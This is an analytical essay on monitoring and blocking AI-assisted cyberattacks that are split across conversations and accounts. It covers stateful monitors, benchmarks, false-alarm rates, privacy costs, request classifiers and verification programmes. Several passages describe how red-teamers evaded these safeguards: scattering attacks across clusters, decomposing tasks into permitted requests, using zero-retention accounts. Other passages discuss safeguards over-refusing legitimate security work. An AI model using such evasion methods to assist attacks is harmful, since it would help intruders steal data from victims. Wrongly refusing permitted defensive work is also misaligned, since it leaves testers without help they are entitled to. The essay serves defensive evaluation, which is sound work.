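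With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor had a delay score of 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. That is about 32 percent lower, close to the improvement of up to 31 percent that the researchers claim. But the two scores were measured at different levels of recall, with the stateful monitor catching 85.0 percent of campaigns and the standard monitor only 68.3 percent.

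The delay score counts a missed campaign at its full length, so a monitor that catches more campaigns gets a lower score even if it is no quicker. For example, if ten campaigns have 40 harmful steps each, a monitor that catches six of them after 10 steps and misses four has an average delay of 22 steps. A monitor that catches eight after 10 steps and misses two has an average delay of 16. The second monitor's score is 27 percent better, though both are equally fast on the campaigns they catch.

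Including missed campaigns still makes sense, because otherwise a monitor that caught only the most obvious attack, immediately, would get a perfect score. But the published comparison doesn't separate catching more campaigns from catching each one earlier. A fairer test of speed would compare delays at the same recall, or only for campaigns that both monitors caught.

The steps also can't be converted into days cut from GTG-1002's delay of up to two weeks. The capture-the-flag agents didn't wait overnight for an operator to approve their work, and nobody has published how many harmful steps GTG-1002 took before the first alert.

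### Six people against the monitor

The researchers also had six people try to get past successive versions of the monitor over two months. These testers could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which real attackers normally can't. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs.

Brown and colleagues found that fairly superficial changes could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters and delay its review. They also found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. They responded by making the monitor consult several related clusters instead of one, and by removing duplicates and ranking the remaining evidence.

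The exercise also unexpectedly helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. People using them tended to reuse variations of the same attempt, even after changing user IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, extra text improved detection at first but soon made little difference.

This is encouraging for a case like GTG-1002, because software that automates an attack tends to repeat its requests. A patient attacker who varied each request would be harder to catch, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still evade the monitor by disguising the requests.

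### Who was missing from the simulated traffic?

The simulated customers were mostly people with ordinary coding and web tasks, so the test does not show how often the monitor would wrongly refuse professional security testers. The test's rules also forbade capture-the-flag exercises, which students and professionals do legitimately. This gave the researchers a clear way to label conversations as harmful, but a provider that applied the same rule would turn away honest customers.

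The ratio of harmless to harmful conversations was also convenient. Anthropic has not published its actual ratio, but 100 to 1 would mean that about one percent of all conversations were part of a divided attack.

In other ways a real provider has an easier job. The test used only text, but a provider also has payment details, connection data, account ages and reports from other companies. It can use a stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini and have people spend days studying suspicious cases. The test shows that shared evidence can improve a monitor, but its percentages don't predict how well Anthropic would do.

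### Can a flag come too early?

Brown and colleagues give better scores to earlier flags on harmful turns. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue that a flag can also come too soon. They created about 6,200 artificial conversations in which an agent uses tools on a user's behalf. In some, the user divides a harmful task into steps. Others contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The rest are harmless or end with the agent refusing.

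For each harmful conversation, the researchers marked a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 25 or 60 earns full credit, while one at message 14 or 71 earns none.

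The table gives results for divided attacks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model and a false positive rate of at most 10 percent. The researchers chose the best threshold separately for each column.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
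| The whole conversation so far | The overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a model picks from the conversation | How suspicious the agent is | 93% | 50% |

The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the test. When they set the thresholds beforehand on separate data, credit fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

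The monitors detected more attacks when they read the whole conversation, but many of their flags came before the window opened, and very few came after it closed. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were reactions to preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's passwords. Two came at steps that were already harmful, and only one had no good reason.

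Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what it triggers. If it automatically ends the conversation, the provider may cut off someone whose preparation had an innocent explanation. If it only adds to a record or prompts an investigator to look, the provider wants it early. An alert while GTG-1002 was still scanning its targets would have been more useful than one during the theft, so the 17 percent in the second row is a poor measure of how often that monitor could have helped in time.

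The researchers made copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false positives because no harm followed, but a monitor that follows an account over time should probably keep a record of refused attempts too, since the same person may try again.

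Pramod and colleagues judge each conversation separately, so their benchmark supports using memory within a conversation but doesn't test linking accounts. Gemma also wrote the agents' messages and the tool results, and language models marked where the harm began. Two different models independently marked 40 conversations and chose exactly the same message in 67.5 percent of them.

### False alarms at a provider's scale

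A false positive rate of 4.30 percent would be unworkable for a large provider. Suppose a provider handles ten million conversations a day and 100 of them belong to divided attacks. The monitor would wrongly flag about 430,000 harmless conversations every day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly 4,500 people working eight hours a day.

If a monitor caught 85 of the 100 harmful conversations and the provider wanted at least half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could raise at most 85 false alarms a day. That requires a false positive rate of 0.00085 percent, about 5,000 times lower than 4.30 percent. The monitors in the Oxford benchmark were much further from that rate. With Gemma, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold at a false positive limit of 2 percent.

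Brown and colleagues avoid human review by letting a model decide, so customers bear the consequences of its mistakes. If false alarms were random, someone who has 100 harmless conversations a month would have a 99 percent chance of being wrongly refused at least once that month. In practice, false alarms would probably affect the same people repeatedly, especially those who work in security.

A more realistic use is to rank accounts or clusters and have people investigate only the most suspicious. If the provider's team could examine 1,000 conversations a day, almost all of them harmless, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01 percent. Brown and colleagues quote no recall figure for a false positive rate below 1.47 percent, which is 147 times as high. The number of divided attacks a monitor would catch at the top of the ranking matters more to a provider than its recall at false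 positive rates of 4 or 10 percent.

A monitor that rereads the entire conversation at every message has to process roughly four times as much text when the conversation doubles in length. Having the monitor reason more doesn't always improve detection. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, asking Alibaba's Qwen3.6 to reason step by step before scoring made its output 38 to 113 times as long and made it slightly worse at recognising divided attacks. Gemma improved a little, with a similar increase in computation.

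### Keeping records on everyone

The provider can only combine evidence it has kept, but storage space is probably not the main obstacle. If an embedding is four kilobytes, embeddings for ten million conversations a day would fill about 1.2 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Brown and colleagues' design uses even less space because it stores only clusters and a limited number of suspicious conversations.

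Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. In the earlier calculation, an attacker who makes one suspicious request a day would reach 66 percent if the provider kept records for 30 days, but never more than 0.06 percent if it kept them for ten days. Some campaigns, such as the nine-month one in Vietnam, last much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps business customers' data by default. The provider could keep just the scores for longer, but investigators would then have little evidence for judging whether an old suspicion was justified.

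The loss of privacy affects all customers, because the provider doesn't know in advance which conversations belong to an attack. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Linking conversations is more intrusive than scanning each one separately, because a record of everything a person asked over several months can reveal an illness, a planned business deal or a political project that no single question would.

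Clustering may also bring a customer's conversation under review because it resembles a stranger's, and excerpts from both may appear in the same file. If the reviewing model makes a mistake, the customer may be unable to understand or appeal the refusal, because the evidence includes the stranger's confidential conversation.

A provider could reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by keeping readable text only for suspicious conversations, storing the rest as embeddings, and restricting who can search them. But embeddings aren't anonymous, because they must preserve enough meaning for the monitor to match them. The provider could also require stronger proof of identity. That would make accounts easier to link without comparing as much text, but it would exclude some legitimate users and require more personal data from the others.

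Zero data retention rules out most of these compromises, because a provider that deletes each request can't combine it with later ones. Keeping even a suspicion score and an embedding would arguably weaken the provider's promise to customers with zero-retention accounts. But if the provider exempts those accounts from stateful monitoring entirely, an attacker who gets hold of one can divide the work without leaving a history, so the provider has to be especially careful about who gets such an account.

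## Can a provider block such an attack at the request instead of finding it afterwards?

A monitor that links conversations has to wait for enough evidence, and an attacker can do harm in the meantime. Blocking a request avoids that wait. Anthropic's classifiers could already stop some answers when GTG-1002 attacked. After the campaign, Anthropic improved those classifiers, prototyped earlier detection, and worked on new ways to investigate attacks spread over many accounts.

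By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that block requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development. Anthropic had also expanded its use of probes to catch behaviour common among the riskiest banned accounts. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) instead of the text. But Anthropic was still developing signals for long chains of autonomous steps and for attacks run through MCP servers, the features that had distinguished GTG-1002.

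### From request to block

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, to write an exploit for a flaw in a company's server. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of the restrictions, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

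The activations exist as soon as the model starts processing a request, so a probe can in principle react before the model has written anything, or at any point during the answer. The probe takes little extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway, and the slower second model reads only what the probe has flagged. Anthropic's chapter on cyber safeguards gives no figure for the delay these checks add.

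On most interfaces, a block on Fable 5 doesn't end in a refusal. The older Opus 4.8 answers instead, with its own safeguards.

As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defines two categories that these models block by default. The last row of the table covers work that needs no special permission.

| Category | Examples | Other customers | Verified professionals |
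|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware, mass theft of data | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Exploiting vulnerabilities, developing attack tools | Blocked by default | Allowed if Anthropic approves |
| Everyday defence | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | Allowed | Allowed |

GTG-1002's cover story would have been much less useful under these rules. In 2025, Claude had to judge whether the operators were honest, but the newer safeguards are supposed to block exploit code whatever the user claims in the conversation. Copying a victim's entire database would fall in the first row. Anthropic's examples don't show how the system treats simple reconnaissance, such as listing the services on one server.

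Checks outside the model are still necessary because a false story can fool it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts authorisation claims it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

### How well the blocks held in tests

In one test, models tried to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, so a block "at the request" can come well into a session. If an agent takes a step every four seconds, 27 turns last less than two minutes, whereas GTG-1002 may have gone unnoticed for two weeks. But this was an easy case to detect, because each run contained the whole task and nobody had disguised its purpose.

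Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals acted as the attacker. It had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short hacking task, and it could split the task into pieces or go back and try again after a block. The attacker completed 73 percent of the tasks when the target was Opus 4.7, 57 percent when it was Opus 4.8 and 5 percent when it was Fable 5.

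| Test | Model and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser exploits | Fable 5's safeguards, API | 407 of 410 runs flagged |
| Automated attacker | Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with default safeguards, and Fable 5; interface not stated | 73%, 57% and 5% of tasks completed |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, in a Claude Code setup without API access | About 100,000 attempts; two tasks completed, no method that worked on most tasks |
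| Private bug bounty | Fable 5, in the same setup | 2,000 submissions, none successful |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards; interface not stated | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; some multi-step attacks after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Fable 5.1; interface not stated | Over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours; no complete exploit with Fable 5.1 alone |

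The automated attacker's result is the most relevant to GTG-1002 because it allowed for task decomposition. Fable 5 did very well, but the tasks were short and the test did not spread them over many accounts. The Opus results may better reflect the attacks Anthropic faces, because the intruders in its September 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. An attacker who could still complete 57 percent of such tasks would have little need for Fable.

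The UK government's AI Security Institute was still testing when Anthropic published its results, and had not reliably completed long attacks. It warned against treating the time it needed as a measure of the safeguards' strength. Participants in the bug bounties, unlike real attackers, also couldn't automate their attempts through the API.

Trajectory Labs' test shows why blocking individual requests can't stop every attack that is split into smaller tasks. Its testers reported 11 possible failures, and in 10 of them they had split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. None of these requests included the overall aim, and Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked requests that did. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, but a less capable model had to supply the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models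 could do about as well alone, though it reports no test of this. A stricter classifier could have blocked some of the pieces, but it would also have blocked programmers fixing their own software. Catching the whole attack would have required linking the requests, as a stateful monitor does.

### Who may ask for an exploit?

A penetration tester who needs exploit code can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). As of early December 2026, it has three tiers.

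| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
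| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

GTG-1002's operators, who posed as security firms, would presumably have had to apply for Red Team Access, which requires evidence that is much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least one year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work.

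Still, these documents mostly establish who the tester is, not whether a particular target has agreed to a test. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and firms that work for clients need separate approval for client work. But the published requirements don't require Anthropic to check a client's consent before each test, so a verified firm that attacked someone without permission could look like any other verified firm until its behaviour revealed the attack.

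The programme addresses the problem of stolen keys by requiring Red Team and Specialized customers to turn API keys off and Defense Access customers to stop using them by 15 December 2026. Anthropic also requires data retention to monitor for misuse, but organisations it has already exempted from retention for Fable or Mythos can join with zero data retention. Investigators would have less evidence about these customers, even though they are allowed to do more.

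OpenAI introduced its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It says it checks individuals' identities automatically and offers higher tiers to people who authenticate themselves as defenders. Customers in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that this model refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled software without its source code.

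Anthropic's Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code but blocks this for compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source. Anthropic loosens a model's safeguards for verified customers. OpenAI does too, and has also trained separate models for its own verified customers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as focusing less on what a model can do and more on who gets access. OpenAI later recommended that most security teams use GPT-5.5 with trusted access rather than the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber.

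OpenAI was much more restrictive with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that only a small group of testers, including the US government, had access to its full cyber capabilities, and that OpenAI declined to name the other organisations.

### The cost to defenders

Many security professionals complained about high refusal rates across the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted defenders.

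When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later reply in which the company promised to make its cyber and biology classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

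It is harder to say how many honest requests the safeguards block. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 falls back to Opus in under 5 percent of sessions. This figure includes justified blocks and blocks in other fields, such as biology, so the share of wrongly interrupted sessions must be lower. But the safeguards probably interrupt a few people much more often than others. If one session in a hundred belonged to a security professional, the system could interrupt all of those sessions and still stay under 5 percent.

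In Anthropic's test of sensitive but harmless questions, Fable 5.1 wrongly refused none through the API and 0.34 percent on the chat website. Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so these rates don't measure how often the classifiers interfere with a tester's work.

Verification also takes time. Two days is a reasonable wait for a company that applies in advance, but GTG-1002 may have needed only three to ten hours to get from a first scan to a stolen database. A company that first discovers the blocks while responding to such an attack would get permission too late. Freelance testers can't get Red Team Access because individuals may apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, according to an October 2026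 version of the programme's rules, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Some legitimate testers will therefore be at a disadvantage because of their country or their clients.

Anthropic admits that its safeguards sometimes block permitted work even for approved users. In July it also expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form for both problems.

SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, as saying that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". Lambert was praising the verification programme, which had given his company access, but his remark also points to its main drawback: the rules delay honest testers but not criminals who get a comparable model elsewhere.

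In the same LessWrong forum essay, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defends the caution, arguing that Anthropic would never have released an unrestricted Fable, so the realistic alternative was for everybody to use Opus all the time. This is persuasive for Fable, since a blocked user still gets an answer from Opus. It is less persuasive for the blocks on Opus and Sonnet, where an unverified tester may get no help with an exploit.

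Blocking requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft barely hinders defenders, because they have hardly any legitimate reason to ask for either. Whether to block exploit development is a harder decision. Established firms can probably manage the application process, but much of the burden falls on freelancers, and attackers can still use other models.

### No malicious activity on Fable or Mythos?

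In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in the cyber operations chapter of its report that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos" and that safeguards greatly reduce the ability to use Mythos for harm. Elsewhere in the report, it mentions one exception, a case of illicit distillation, which falls outside cyber operations.

The report covers about 274 days, from December 2025 to August 2026. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so it was public for at most 84 of them. Anthropic described five intruders at length over the whole period. If Fable had attracted such cases at the same rate as all the older models together, Anthropic would have found about 1.5 in 84 days, and the chance of finding none would be *e*<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 22 percent. Finding none among the major cases would therefore be fairly unsurprising even if Fable's safeguards did nothing, and less surprising still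 if some attacks took months to detect.

The result would mean much more if Anthropic's statement covered every account it investigated. The study of 832 banned accounts covered one year, which is about 190 accounts per 84 days. If 5 percent of those had used Fable, the expected number of cases would be nine or ten, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 10,000. Short exposure would then be a poor explanation for the absence of cases. But the statement appears in a description of the case studies, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it applies more widely.

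Restricted access probably explains much of Mythos's record. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company first gave Mythos to a small group of organisations in April. At least one intruder, GTG-50020, tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. Any paying customer could use Fable, so restricted access can't explain its record in the same way.

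The safeguards may well have helped too, since the automated attacker rarely succeeded against Fable 5. They could also have affected how Anthropic counted misuse. When Fable 5 blocks a request for an exploit, Opus 4.8 usually answers it. If Anthropic recorded the rest of such a session as Opus activity, the misuse would be missing from Fable's count even though the attacker had chosen Fable. Anthropic has not explained how it counts these sessions.

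Anthropic may also have missed some attacks. A request that gets past both the probe and the second classifier produces no alert, so investigators would need another clue, such as an outside tip, to find it. The UK AI Security Institute's results show that skilled people could get at least some harmful help from Fable 5, but not that any attacker did.

Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many accounts it banned for trying to misuse Fable, including those whose requests went to Opus. Many failed attempts and few successes would be good evidence that the safeguards work. If there were hardly any attempts, attackers may not have tried Fable much yet. Reviewers could also check a random sample of Fable's unflagged coding sessions. If they found no attacks in 10,000 sessions, the true rate would probably be below about 3 in 10,000, provided they could recognise an attack.
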